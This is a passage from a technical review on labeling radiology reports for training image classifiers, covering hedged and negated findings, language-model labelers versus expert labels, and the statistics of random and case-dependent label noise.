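Comparing the best and worst rules for each finding showed a statistically significant difference for atelectasis, where labeling hedged statements "present" beat labeling them "absent", and for cardiomegaly, where giving them a third class beat dropping the cases. No rule was best for every finding, so the final model used "present" for atelectasis and edema, a third class for cardiomegaly and effusion, and self-training for consolidation.

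Converting "uncertain" to "present" gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues trace this to the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which is very common and makes both labels uncertain. When radiologists reviewed the images, they often decided that the patient had atelectasis and no consolidation, which made "present" right for the first label and wrong for the second.

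Most of the uncertain cardiomegaly cases, by contrast, were hearts of borderline size, which radiologists described with phrases like "minimal cardiac enlargement". A network that never trains on such hearts will probably do badly on them. These explanations are plausible, although Irvin and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results.

The comparison used only 200 studies, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two atelectasis results, 0.806 to 0.910 and 0.751 to 0.872, overlap considerably. For each rule, the team also picked the best saved versions of its networks by their AUC on those same studies, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. Changing a target from 0 to 0.2 could also make a network's probabilities much more accurate without changing how it ranks the images, and therefore without changing the AUC.

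The radiologists who set the reference standard could mark a finding "uncertain likely", which counted as present, or "uncertain unlikely", which counted as absent. The training labels had only one kind of "uncertain", so a conversion rule had to treat findings the radiologist thought likely the same as findings the radiologist doubted.

The review *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no consensus on how to handle uncertain labels. It leans toward keeping the uncertainty in the labels and recommends that dataset publishers document how they handled it. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) still turns each three-way label into two yes-or-no versions. The choice may matter little for some models. In *GreenRFM*, five ways of handling uncertainty gave AUCs of 0.860 to 0.871, even though the labeler agreed with a radiologist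 on only 63.5% of hedged sentences.

### Turning wording into a probability

A developer who wants to use probabilities as targets needs a number for each hedge. Earlier researchers asked doctors to rate phrases directly, but the ratings varied too much between doctors. Rabaey and colleagues instead had language models compare sentences, then turned the comparisons into numbers.

The team had Google's Gemini pick out the words that expressed doubt about each of the 2,066 hedged findings. They checked by hand the 568 cases where Gemini picked out more than one phrase. They kept every phrase that came up at least ten times, which left 42.

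They then compared every phrase with every other, for a total of 861 pairs. For each pair, they drew ten pairs of example sentences and replaced the name of the finding with a placeholder. Four models (Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model) each chose the sentence in which the finding was more certainly present, producing 34,440 judgments.

TrueSkill, a rating system originally built for competitive gaming, then turned the judgments into a ranking. Each phrase starts with a score of 25 and gains points when it wins a comparison, with more points for an unexpected win. The order of the comparisons affects the scores, so the team ran the program ten times in different orders and averaged the results. "Most likely" scored highest, at 43.44, and "less likely" scored lowest, at 7.07.

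The team scored each of the 2,066 sentences separately instead of giving it the score of its phrase, because context such as "given patient history" in "probably pneumonia given patient history" adds to what the phrase expresses. They entered each sentence into the ranking as a new player, and the program matched it against phrases with similar scores until its rank had stayed the same for ten rounds or it had played 100 rounds. This cost about 4.5 cents per sentence.

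The last step converts scores to probabilities. Two radiologists read ten sentences containing "most likely" and ten containing "less likely", and placed each on a scale from certainly absent to certainly present. Their averages were 0.839 and 0.170. The team then fitted an S-shaped curve through these two points:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089(*s* − 24.89)))

Here *s* is the TrueSkill score. A sentence with a score of 24.89 gets a probability of 0.5, and one with a score of 35 gets 0.71. The average over all hedged findings was 0.459.

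To check the ranking, six doctors chose the more certain phrase in each of 50 pairs. On average they agreed with the ranking on 78% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One general practitioner agreed on 66% and an internist on 86%. The ranking therefore reflects fairly well how doctors order these phrases by certainty.

### Rankings and real frequencies

The doctors' agreement supports the order of the phrases but not the probabilities, which depend on two radiologists' impressions of two phrases and on the shape of the curve. The radiologists were judging how certain the wording sounded, and nobody checked how many of the patients had the finding.

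A probability is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency. Of all the patients a radiologist gives a 30% chance of pneumonia, 30% should have it. Probabilities can rank cases perfectly without being calibrated. If "possible" is assigned 0.4 and "cannot be excluded" 0.3, but the disease is present in 20% and 10% of those cases, the order is right but both numbers are far too high.

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, compared hedged phrases in chest X-ray reports with the results of CT, a more detailed scan. They collected 2,662 pairs of X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital and treated the CT report as the truth. They took the meaning of each phrase from a survey of radiologists and represented it as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number, because people use "likely" for a range of probabilities, and that range differs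 from person to person.

Findings that radiologists called "possible" were generally present more often than the word suggests, and findings they called "likely" were present less often. Radiologists tended to be underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection. They also differed in which words they preferred and in how well those words matched the CT. For edema, Wang and colleagues recommend that radiologists write "may" instead of "likely", and even instead of stating plainly that edema is present. A label of 1 can therefore be too high even for an unhedged finding.

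The CT reports are an imperfect ground truth, since they also contain hedges and a small language model extracted the findings from them. Patients who have both scans are also not typical of everyone who has a chest X-ray. But the differences between findings are a problem for Rabaey and colleagues' method. The method gives the language models a placeholder instead of the finding's name, so "likely atelectasis" and "likely infection" get about the same number if the rest of the sentence is the same.

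The right probability to assign to a hedge also depends on the disease's prevalence. Suppose radiologists write "cannot be excluded" about 30% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, they will write it about 30 ill and 90 healthy patients in every 1,000, so 25% of the patients with this hedge are ill. Where only 2% have the disease, they will write it about 6 ill and 98 healthy patients, so about 6% are ill. A table of phrases and probabilities from one hospital can therefore be wrong at another, even if the radiologists write in the same way.

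An inaccurate probability may still be a better target than 0 or 1. In the example with 200 pneumonias among 1,000 patients, a network that outputs 0.4 has an average loss of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for one that outputs the correct 0.2 and 0.93 for one that outputs 0.01. Rough probabilities are enough for a developer who mainly wants to avoid extreme mistakes, but a developer who wants the output to be a trustworthy risk needs to measure how often each hedged finding is really present.

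There is some evidence that probabilities help image models. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had a language model read chest X-ray reports and output a probability from 0% to 100% for each finding. Adding these probabilities to the training of an image classifier gave a small but statistically significant improvement in AUC. The probabilities, better yes-or-no labels and information about where each finding was together gave a gain of 1.1 percentage points over the best competing labeler. *Rep-GLS* (2025) builds on label smoothing, a standard technique that moves labels of 0 and 1 slightly toward the middle. It sets the size of the shift by how much doubt the radiologist expressed. Rabaey and colleagues have not yet trained an image model on their probabilities.

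### Hedges in reports on collarbones, elbows and thumbs

Kreutzer and colleagues' study shows that a labeler can be very accurate overall and still miss many hedges. Across the three body parts and two hospitals, GPT-4o got between 98.1% and 99.0% of the labels right. But people checking the test reports by hand found uncertain labels in 238, and GPT-4o detected only 147 of these (62%). For collarbones at the team's own hospital, it detected two of nine.

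These misses barely affect the accuracy because hedges were rare. Of the 151,248 labels that GPT-4o produced for training and validation, only 765 (about 0.5%) were "uncertain". But only 6,429 were "true", so the uncertain ones could still matter for individual findings.

The prompt also put very different hedges into one class, listing both "most likely" and "cannot be ruled out" as signs of uncertainty. The radiologists in Rabaey and colleagues' study gave "most likely" a probability of 0.84, so converting it to "absent" will usually be a mistake, though the same conversion may usually be correct for "cannot be ruled out". Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but had too few hedges to divide them into levels.

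On the test images from the team's own hospital, the "inclusive" model (uncertain labels set to "true") and the "exclusive" one (set to "false") had almost identical average AUCs:

| Body part | Inclusive | Exclusive | Uncertain labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collarbone | 0.80 | 0.81 | 42 |
| Elbow | 0.80 | 0.80 | 492 |
| Thumb | 0.76 | 0.78 | 231 |

No single finding showed a significant difference either. But the team points out that with so few uncertain labels, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

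Elbow fractures provide the best test because the rule changed many of their labels. The exclusive training set had 379 elbows with a fracture and the inclusive one had 505, a third more. The AUC was 0.88 for the exclusive model and 0.87 for the inclusive one, so the choice of rule seems to have made little difference to the network's performance on this finding.

None of the collarbone fracture labels were uncertain, so the inclusive and exclusive models trained on the same 379 fractures. Yet at the cutoffs the team had chosen, the inclusive model detected 80% of the fractures in the test set and the exclusive model detected 91%, although their AUCs were similar (0.95 and 0.94). Almost all of the gap in sensitivity must come from chance differences in training and the choice of cutoff, so a gap of that size for another finding would be weak evidence that the conversion rule matters.

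Without a model trained on human labels, the study also cannot show whether GPT-4o's missed hedges and other labeling errors lowered the AUC. When GPT-4o missed a hedge in the training reports, it output "true" or "false", and that label went into both models unchanged, as did its other mistakes. If these errors lowered the AUC, they probably lowered it for both models, so comparing the two would not reveal it. The comparison can show only that converting the detected hedges one way or the other made little difference.

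A third model, trained on the same images with expert-checked labels, would help to answer this. If it also averaged 0.80 on elbows, the labeling errors probably had little effect, and the limit would come from the small number of cases or from findings that are hard to see on an X-ray. If it reached 0.85, better labels would be worth paying for. As a much smaller first step, the team could have used follow-up images, where they existed, to settle the 765 uncertain training and validation labels, as they did for the test sets. This would have shown how often a fracture reported with hedging was real, and so which conversion rule was closer to the truth.

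## Negated statements

Negated findings should be easier to label than hedged ones because the radiologist has committed to an answer, but the labeler still has to work out which part of the sentence the negating word applies to, called its negation scope. In "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax", the scope of "no" includes both findings. In "Tibial shaft fractures without displacement", the scope of "without" includes only the displacement. A labeler that extended the scope to the whole phrase would wrongly mark the fractures as absent.

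The fracture example comes from *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of radiology reports from Taiwan. Linguists have also marked scopes by hand. In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) marked negating and hedging words and their scopes in more than 20,000 sentences from medical records and biology papers. They kept each marked word or phrase as short as possible and each scope as long as the grammar allowed, according to *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations*.

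A labeler doesn't need to match such scopes exactly, because the label depends only on whether the finding is inside the scope. In "No US evidence of thrombosis at bilateral lower extremities" (US means ultrasound), the label for thrombosis is "absent" whether the labeler ends the scope at "thrombosis" or at "extremities".

### Past, conditional and family-history statements

A record can also name a disease without affirming or denying that the patient has it now, as when a doctor notes a past illness, a relative's illness, or what to do if a problem develops. The 2010 i2b2 dataset, a standard collection of hospital notes, sorts mentions of medical problems into six classes. In *Beyond Negation Detection*, Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) tested several systems on this dataset, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they trained for the task. They work for a company that sells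 this kind of software.

| Class | Example | Mentions | Trained Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | patient became hypoxic (short of oxygen) | 8,622 | 0.976 | 0.937 |
| Absent | no evidence of diarrhea | 2,594 | 0.975 | 0.891 |
| Possible | stroke, likely from a clot in the neck | 652 | 0.759 | 0.692 |
| Hypothetical | tablets to take as needed for pain | 445 | 0.911 | 0.677 |
| Conditional | short of breath after one flight of stairs | 148 | no separate score | no separate score |
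| Someone else | mother had a heart attack in her 50s | 131 | 0.943 | 0.805 |

The trained model did about as well on negated findings as on affirmed ones. Kocaman and colleagues found conditional statements hard to tell from hypothetical ones, and no system scored above 0.60 on them.

The classes differ between datasets. The i2b2 scheme has no class for past conditions. In the prompt that Kocaman and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the worked example is a patient taking blood thinners because of a history of leg clots, and the answer given is "present". *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), a set of 400 questions about hospital records, has a separate "historical" class for cases like "former smoker". "Conditional" also has different meanings in the two schemes. The i2b2 patient who gets short of breath on the stairs does have the symptom, but the *ClinicalBench* example, "if febrile, start antibiotics",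 can apply to a patient with no fever. A developer who converted every conditional statement to "absent" would mislabel the i2b2 patient.

Family history needs a different conversion because "Mother had breast cancer" does not indicate whether the patient has it. The correct output is a blank, as for any unmentioned finding.

### Hard sentences

The first two sentences below are invented. The others come from Weng and colleagues, Stinard, and a Japanese study described after the table.

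| Sentence | Finding | Correct label | Likely wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No change in the effusion." | effusion | present | absent |
| "The effusion has not resolved." | effusion | present | absent |
| "acute infarct cannot be excluded" | infarct | uncertain | absent |
| "(–) Metastasis" | metastasis | absent | present |
| "Nontumoral lesion" | tumor | absent | present |
| "Diarrhea, nausea negative." | diarrhea | probably absent | present |
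| "No CT evidence of acute infarct. Suggest MRI to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated." | acute infarct | absent | uncertain |
| "history of heart failure" | heart failure | present | absent |
| "edema, likely due to noncompliance" | edema | present | uncertain |

In "No change in the effusion", "no" applies to "change". The sentence implies that the patient has an effusion, since only an existing effusion can stay the same. "No new effusion" is less clear, because the patient may still have an old one.

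Double negatives don't follow a simple rule. "Not resolved" means the finding is still present, because "resolved" means it has gone away. "Cannot be excluded" also combines two negatives, but it means the finding may or may not be present.

Radiologists often shorten a denial to a symbol, as in "(–) Metastasis", or to a single word after a colon, as in "Dense MCA sign: No" (a CT sign of stroke). These forms have almost no grammar for a labeler to use. If software removes punctuation before labeling, "(–) Metastasis" becomes "Metastasis".

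Lists that end in a single "negative" are hard even for people to interpret. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) used two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemma 2, to extract symptoms from 773 notes written at five Japanese clinics. They found that many of the models' mistakes were in lists like "Diarrhea, nausea negative," but they don't give a count. The natural reading is that the patient has neither symptom, but the doctor could also have meant diarrhea without nausea. "Abdominal pain and vomiting. Wheezing negative." is harder, because the full stop suggests that the first two symptoms are present.

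Yoshihara and colleagues think that even experts would struggle to agree on such notes. Only one physician had labeled 106 of the 151 test notes, so for some of these lists the "correct" label may be just one doctor's reading. Training on local notes could teach a model what the doctors at these clinics usually mean. Yoshihara and colleagues report that training helped with ambiguous wording in general, and it raised the larger Gemma model's average F1 from 0.863 to 0.906. For stomach and bowel symptoms, though, which had only 22 positive labels in the test set, F1 was 0.955 both before and after training.

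The sentence pair about the infarct (tissue that has died for lack of blood, here in a stroke) is difficult for another reason. The radiologist sees no acute infarct on the CT and suggests an MRI because CT can miss a very recent one. "Exclude" describes the purpose of the MRI, not a result. The label "absent" is right if it is meant to describe the CT image, but the report doesn't contain enough information to label whether the patient is having a stroke.

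### Labels from experts and from language models

Weng and colleagues asked whether labels from a language model could replace an expert's when training a small model to detect negation. Their hospital system highlights alarming words such as "dissection" in reports and can page a doctor about them. If the system doesn't account for negation, up to 40% of the highlighted words can be false alarms, and doctors may start ignoring the alerts.

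One study used 6,000 English-language reports by 78 radiologists at three branches of one hospital. A radiologist had marked every negated passage. A second physician independently marked 1,000 of the reports, and the two agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.957. About 15% of all words were in marked passages. Ordinary negated sentences made up 84% of the passages, and symbols or telegraphic forms made up 14%.

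Three language models then labeled the training reports: OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. The prompt gave each model ten worked examples and instructed it to delete the negated passages and return everything else unchanged. A program compared the shortened text with the original and labeled every missing word as negated.

The team trained three small BERT-type text models on five sets of labels. One set came from each of the three language models, and two came from the radiologist. The team chose the radiologist's reports at random for one set and balanced them by type of negation for the other. For each set, they used 28 training sizes, from 42 to 4,200 reports, and drew three different samples at each size, which gave 1,260 trained models. They then tested whether each model removed the right occurrences of 12 alert words in 1,200 other reports.

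Models trained on language-model labels did worse. In training sets of up to 840 reports, their F1 was lower by 0.042 on average than that of models trained on expert labels. From 1,260 reports upward, the gap was 0.022. Balancing the sample made no significant difference. With all 4,200 reports, chosen at random, the F1 scores were:

| | Expert labels | GPT-5.3 Chat labels | Gemma 4 labels | Qwen3.6-Plus labels |
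|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.985 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.924 |
| ALBERT | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.947 |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT | 0.984 | 0.969 | 0.963 | 0.967 |
| The language model itself | | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.950 |

GPT-5.3 Chat was the best of the three language models when used directly, at 0.974. Models trained on expert labels beat it by only 0.009 on average with the larger training sets, a barely significant difference, and had no significant advantage with the smaller ones.

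The best teacher, GPT-5.3 Chat, did not produce significantly better students. In the larger training sets, models trained on its labels averaged 0.005 higher than those trained on Gemma's and 0.013 higher than those trained on Qwen's. Weng and colleagues conclude that a cheaper teacher may do as well when all the candidates are good. That is reasonable for Gemma, but the evidence is weaker for Qwen, because the confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.028 and two of its three fully trained students scored lowest in their rows. The team also developed the prompt on GPT-5.3 Chat, which may have put the other two teachers at a disadvantage.

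GPT-5.3 Chat labeled the 4,200 training reports for about $76, and developing the prompt took an estimated 6 to 12 hours of an expert's time. Labeling the reports by hand would take 63 to 126 hours, so the language model is cheaper if the expert earns more than $0.64 to $1.50 an hour. Once trained, ALBERT processed the 1,200 test reports in under a minute for one cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost $21.80. A hospital would still need some expert labels to check the result.

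### What the trained models got wrong

Models trained on the full training set caught between 94% and 99.5% of the alert words in ordinary negated sentences, whichever labels they had learned from. However, BERT caught 97% of symbols and telegraphic forms after training on expert labels but only 66% after training on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels.

BERT did much worse on the telegraphic forms in the test reports than its teacher, GPT-5.3 Chat, which caught 97% of them. Gemma caught 82%, but the three models trained on its labels did better, catching 87% to 93%. A teacher's error rate on a type of sentence is therefore a poor predictor of its student's.

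The team also examined one pair of ALBERT models, one trained on expert labels and the other on GPT-5.3 Chat's. The first model got 29 alert words right that the second got wrong. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake on 13 of them. Only the second model made the other 16 mistakes. It wrongly removed 11 words and missed five negations, four of which were telegraphic.

The 13 shared mistakes suggest that the student learned some of its teacher's error patterns, but they don't prove it, because the student was not trained on the teacher's labels for the test reports and the same sentences may be hard for both models. The review also covers only one pair of models and leaves out the words that the expert-trained model got wrong.

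The mistake counts here are estimates calculated from the published scores. The test reports had 1,160 alert words that should have been removed. GPT-5.3 Chat missed about 17 of them and wrongly removed about 44 other words. The best BERT model missed about 11 and wrongly removed about 23. For both, the more common mistake was to treat a finding that the radiologist had reported or suspected as absent.

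### A labeling scheme built for alerts

Weng and colleagues' labels indicate whether a word should trigger an alert, which is not quite the same as whether the finding is absent. Their "negative" class includes plain denials, the sentence pair about the MRI, and findings that the radiologist could not assess, for example because the patient had moved. Everything else goes into the other class, so "acute infarct" and "acute infarct cannot be excluded" get the same label.

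Treating a finding that the radiologist couldn't assess as absent makes sense for alerts, since nobody wants to be paged about it. It would be a mistake when training an image model, because a scan too blurred to show a clot would be labeled as having no clot. The scheme also doesn't distinguish "present" from "uncertain", so an F1 of 0.974 doesn't show how well GPT-5.3 Chat would make that distinction.

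The test provides very little evidence about performance on the more unusual cases in the "negative" class, because only nine of the alert words in the test reports were in passages like the MRI suggestion or the unassessable scan, and none were part of words like "nontumoral". The results also come from a single hospital system. About 23% of the test patients had other reports in the training or validation data, but excluding those patients barely changed the scores.

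### Trigger patterns and their mistakes

The labeler in ClinicalBench builds on NegEx and uses 122 trigger patterns, such as "denies" and "no evidence of", instead of a language model. Stinard, a physician who also designed the system, checked its output on 189 mentions from the records of 43 patients at a Boston hospital. The F1 for negated findings was 0.970. Only half of the "possible" labels were right, mostly because the patterns matched words like "likely" near a finding that was definitely present.

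The score for negation may be too high, because Stinard sampled mentions by the label the system had given them. Of the 50 sampled mentions labeled "present", 49 were right, but the records contain almost 11,000 such mentions. If 2% of those are wrong, there are about 220 errors, including any negation that the patterns missed completely.

A later audit found problems that the test of single mentions had missed. The system had helped write the reference answers for the 400 questions, and when Stinard reviewed 120 of the questions, 78 had problems. The largest group, 28 questions, had problems that came from the trigger patterns, though Stinard's examples are not missed negations. The system had turned "history of heart failure" into "heart failure is resolved", although doctors use the phrase for a chronic disease that the patient still has. It had read "edema, likely due to noncompliance"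 as doubt about the edema, when the doubt was about the cause. It had also recorded a patient's own irregular heartbeat as family history.

The "historical" class had an F1 of 0.966 on the 189 mentions. Stinard's definition of "historical" is "previously true, not necessarily current", so a correct label can still cause an error when a later step converts it to "resolved".

### How much of the problem remains

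Negation is now a small problem in ordinary sentences from English radiology reports, where the three language models that Weng and colleagues tested caught 95% to 99% of the alert words. Small models run on a hospital's own computers can do far worse without training. Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, tested two of them on German emergency notes. One marked only about a quarter of the negations, though the test used just 15% of 150 notes.

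Even a good labeler can have low precision on a rare finding that radiologists routinely deny. If radiologists mention pneumothorax in 1,000 X-ray reports and deny it in 980 of them, GPT-5.3 Chat's 1.2% miss rate on ordinary negated sentences would add about 12 false "present" labels to the 20 true ones.

Most of the remaining difficulty is in short forms, lists, and statements about the past or about causes. A better model or prompt can probably fix errors on short forms like "(–) Metastasis", since GPT-5.3 Chat already gets 97% of them right. But the note may not contain enough information to label "Diarrhea, nausea negative." correctly. A labeler that has to answer yes or no will sometimes guess wrong, so "uncertain" is the safer output unless someone can ask the clinic what its doctors mean.

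## Random and systematic label errors

Two sets of silver labels with the same error rate can produce very different models, depending largely on whether the errors occur at random or are concentrated in the same kind of case. Researchers use this distinction to divide label noise, the difference between the training labels and the correct ones, into three kinds.

### Three kinds of noise

Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, as when a faulty script flips one label in ten at random.

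Under class-conditional noise, the error rate depends only on whether the finding is truly present. For example, a labeler might miss 30% of both obvious and subtle pneumonias and wrongly report pneumonia in 5% of patients without it.

Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error also depends on features of the individual case. A labeler that misreads "mildly enlarged heart" makes most of its mistakes on borderline hearts. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which people mislabel more often than a clear one.

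Researchers often add artificial errors to clean labels to test how the errors affect a model. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses uniform errors because they are controlled and widely used, which allows a fair comparison of methods, but it calls instance-dependent noise more realistic. It adds that a common simulation of instance-dependent noise ties the errors to randomly chosen directions in the data, so they may not resemble the mistakes experts make.

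The kind of noise also depends on the downstream model. Errors caused by misspellings, for example, are instance-dependent for a text model but close to random for an image model.

### What a model learns from class-conditional noise

Under class-conditional noise, a short formula gives the probability that a model learns to predict for a group of images that look alike. The formula uses *p*, the true probability that an image in the group shows the finding; *a*, the chance that the labeler marks an absent finding "present"; and *b*, the chance that it marks a present finding "absent".

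An image can get the label "present" in two ways. Either the finding is there and the labeler catches it, which has probability (1 − *b*)*p*, or the finding is absent and the labeler reports it anyway, which has probability *a*(1 − *p*). The share of "present" labels in the group is therefore

*q* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output matches the share of "present" labels, so with enough data the network learns *q* instead of *p*. The table shows the result for three sets of error rates:

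| True probability *p* | *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.30 | 20% uniform noise | 40% uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

In every column, *q* rises with *p*, as it does whenever *a* + *b* is below 1, because *p* is then multiplied by a positive number. The network still ranks the images correctly, so its AUC need not fall. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with first showing that maximizing AUC on such labels gives the same best model as maximizing it on clean ones. If *a* + *b* equals 1, every image gets the same *q* and the labels are useless. If the sum exceeds 1, the ranking is reversed.

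The cutoff is less robust than the ranking. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.30, the output reaches 0.5 when

0.05 + 0.65*p* = 0.5, which gives *p* = 0.69

A model with the usual cutoff of 0.5 therefore predicts "present" only when the true probability is above 0.69, so it predicts "absent" for a patient with a 60% chance of pneumonia. The earlier example of radiologists who mention only 56% of enlarged hearts is a special case, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.44.

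Uniform noise doesn't move this cutoff. When *a* and *b* are equal, a true probability of 0.5 still gives an output of 0.5.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct the cutoff. In the example, an output of 0.375 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5, so lowering the cutoff to 0.375 solves the problem. The developer could also convert every output to a true probability with *p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). But the developer can't determine *a* and *b* from the silver labels alone, so someone has to check a sample of the labels.

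These guarantees assume unlimited data. With limited data, noise matters because it shrinks the differences that the network has to detect. Under 40% uniform noise, images with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are labeled "present" 42% and 58% of the time, which shrinks the gap from 0.80 to 0.16. Detecting a gap one-fifth as large takes at least 25 times as many examples, since the number needed grows with the square of the shrinkage. At 20% noise, it takes at least 2.8 times as many.

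Correcting the loss function for known error rates can magnify chance fluctuations along with the signal. The correction in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) divides by 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the error rates of the two classes, which multiplies the loss terms by up to 5 at 40% uniform noise.

### Errors that depend on the case

If the error rates differ from case to case, the formula still holds for each group of similar images, but *a* and *b* vary between groups. The network can then rank images in the wrong order even if *a* + *b* is below 1 in every group.

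Suppose one group of X-rays shows borderline hearts, 70% of which are truly enlarged. Radiologists tend to describe them as "mildly enlarged", and the labeler misses 60% of the enlarged ones. In another group, the outline of the heart is partly hidden and only 40% of the hearts are enlarged, but the radiologists use plain words and the labeler misses only 5% of the enlarged ones. In both groups, the labeler wrongly marks 5% of the normal hearts as enlarged.

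| Group | True probability | *a* | *b* | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline hearts | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.295 |
| Partly hidden hearts | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.41 |

The network wrongly learns that partly hidden hearts are more likely to be enlarged. More data labeled the same way won't help, because the network has already learned what the labels contain. Lowering the cutoff won't help either, because any cutoff low enough to catch the borderline hearts also flags the partly hidden ones.

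*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that a cutoff of 0.5 remains correct if each case is equally likely to be mislabeled in either direction and that chance is always below one half, however much it varies between cases. The ranking of cases may change, however. An image with a true probability of 0.9 and an error rate of 40% gets an output of 0.58, while one with a true probability of 0.7 and no errors gets 0.70, so their order is reversed even though both stay above 0.5.

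Even this guarantee is of limited use in medicine, where developers choose lower cutoffs because a missed disease is often worse than a false alarm. Suppose a hospital wants to flag every patient whose true risk is above 0.2. Menon and colleagues show that the right cutoff on the output is 0.2 + 0.6*f* for a case with error rate *f*. The cutoff is then 0.20 for a case the labeler never gets wrong and 0.38 for one it gets wrong 30% of the time, so no single cutoff works for both.

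The ranking stays the same if the errors meet two conditions. Both error rates must be highest for cases with a true probability near 0.5 and fall as that probability approaches 0 or 1, and the difference *b* − *a* must not grow as the finding becomes more probable. Menon and colleagues consider the first condition a reasonable description of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases. The heart example fails the second, because *b* − *a* rises from 0 for the partly hidden hearts to 0.55 for the more probable borderline ones.

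There is less reason to expect this pattern from a labeler that reads reports than from a human who reads images, because the labeler makes mistakes when the wording is hard, and a radiologist can describe an obvious finding in unusual words. If the labeler always misreads a phrase, *b* is 1 for the affected cases, so even the condition that *a* + *b* stays below 1 fails for them.

### The errors language models make

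Language models' labeling errors are not uniform. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines a task in which a model reads a sentence and picks one of nine relations between two nouns, such as cause and effect. Llama-3-70b, a language model from 2024, got about half the labels wrong. The team compared these errors with artificial errors at the same rate.

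When errors were uniform, each relation had about the same share of wrong labels. Llama's accuracy varied widely between relations, and its wrong answers tended to be close in meaning to the right ones. Other language models confused similar pairs of relations, so checking one model's labels with another would miss some errors.

Ye and colleagues then trained BERT on each set of labels and tested it on correct ones:

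| Errors in the training labels (about half of all labels) | Accuracy of BERT | Accuracy with their correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 65.1% | 74.3% |
| Artificial, depending on the sentence | 59.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3-70b's own | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| Always to one fixed wrong relation | 41.0% | 59.6% |

BERT could recover from uniform errors because the wrong labels were spread over eight relations, so the right relation was still the most common label for each type of sentence. It recovered much less from Llama's errors, scoring about four points above Llama's accuracy of 47.5%.

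The correction method, SiDyP, first trains BERT on the noisy labels and tracks each text's position relative to the others during training. Texts that stay far from others with the same label are probably mislabeled. For every text, the method takes one or more candidate labels from the text's nearest trusted neighbors and gives each a weight. A second model then learns to reconstruct the right label from the text and the noisy label, and its predictions adjust the weights as it trains.

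SiDyP raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points when the language models labeled without worked examples and 7.3 points when they had some. The gain was largest where the labels were worst, reaching 12.7 points on the relation task with Llama's labels. For sorting news posts into 20 topics, the gain was 1.5 points, and the corrected model, at 72.7%, still did worse than Llama itself, at 74.0%.

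The method assumes that texts with the same true label lie close together and that most trusted neighbors have correct labels. If a language model mislabels every text of a certain kind, a text's neighbors will have the same wrong label, and the method will not detect the error. The tests included no medical records, so the size of the gain for radiology reports is unknown.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, found a similar difference with another kind of model, which classifies an item from its own features and those of linked items. They had GPT-4o-mini label ten datasets, then added artificial errors to the correct labels at the same rate for comparison. On nine of the ten datasets, GPT-4o-mini's errors lowered accuracy more than uniform errors did.

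The clearest case is a set of history books in 12 categories, where 32% of the labels were wrong. A model trained on clean labels had an accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 82.4% with uniform errors and 66.5% with GPT-4o-mini's errors. GPT-4o-mini put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World", which is understandable from the title. Other books on Islam may well get the same wrong label, and a model can learn that pattern.

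Kim and colleagues generated ten sets of labels for a collection of research papers. Uniform random errors affected different papers in each set, while the language model kept mislabeling the same ones. Relabeling with the same model and taking a majority vote would therefore leave many of its errors uncorrected.

Errors on hard cases can do less damage than this. Kim and colleagues also placed artificial errors on the books that a trained model was least sure about, and accuracy fell only to 81.5%. This fits the theory of Menon and colleagues, in which errors concentrated near the boundary between classes can leave the ranking intact. Across the datasets, performance was worse when wrong labels were concentrated in a few categories.

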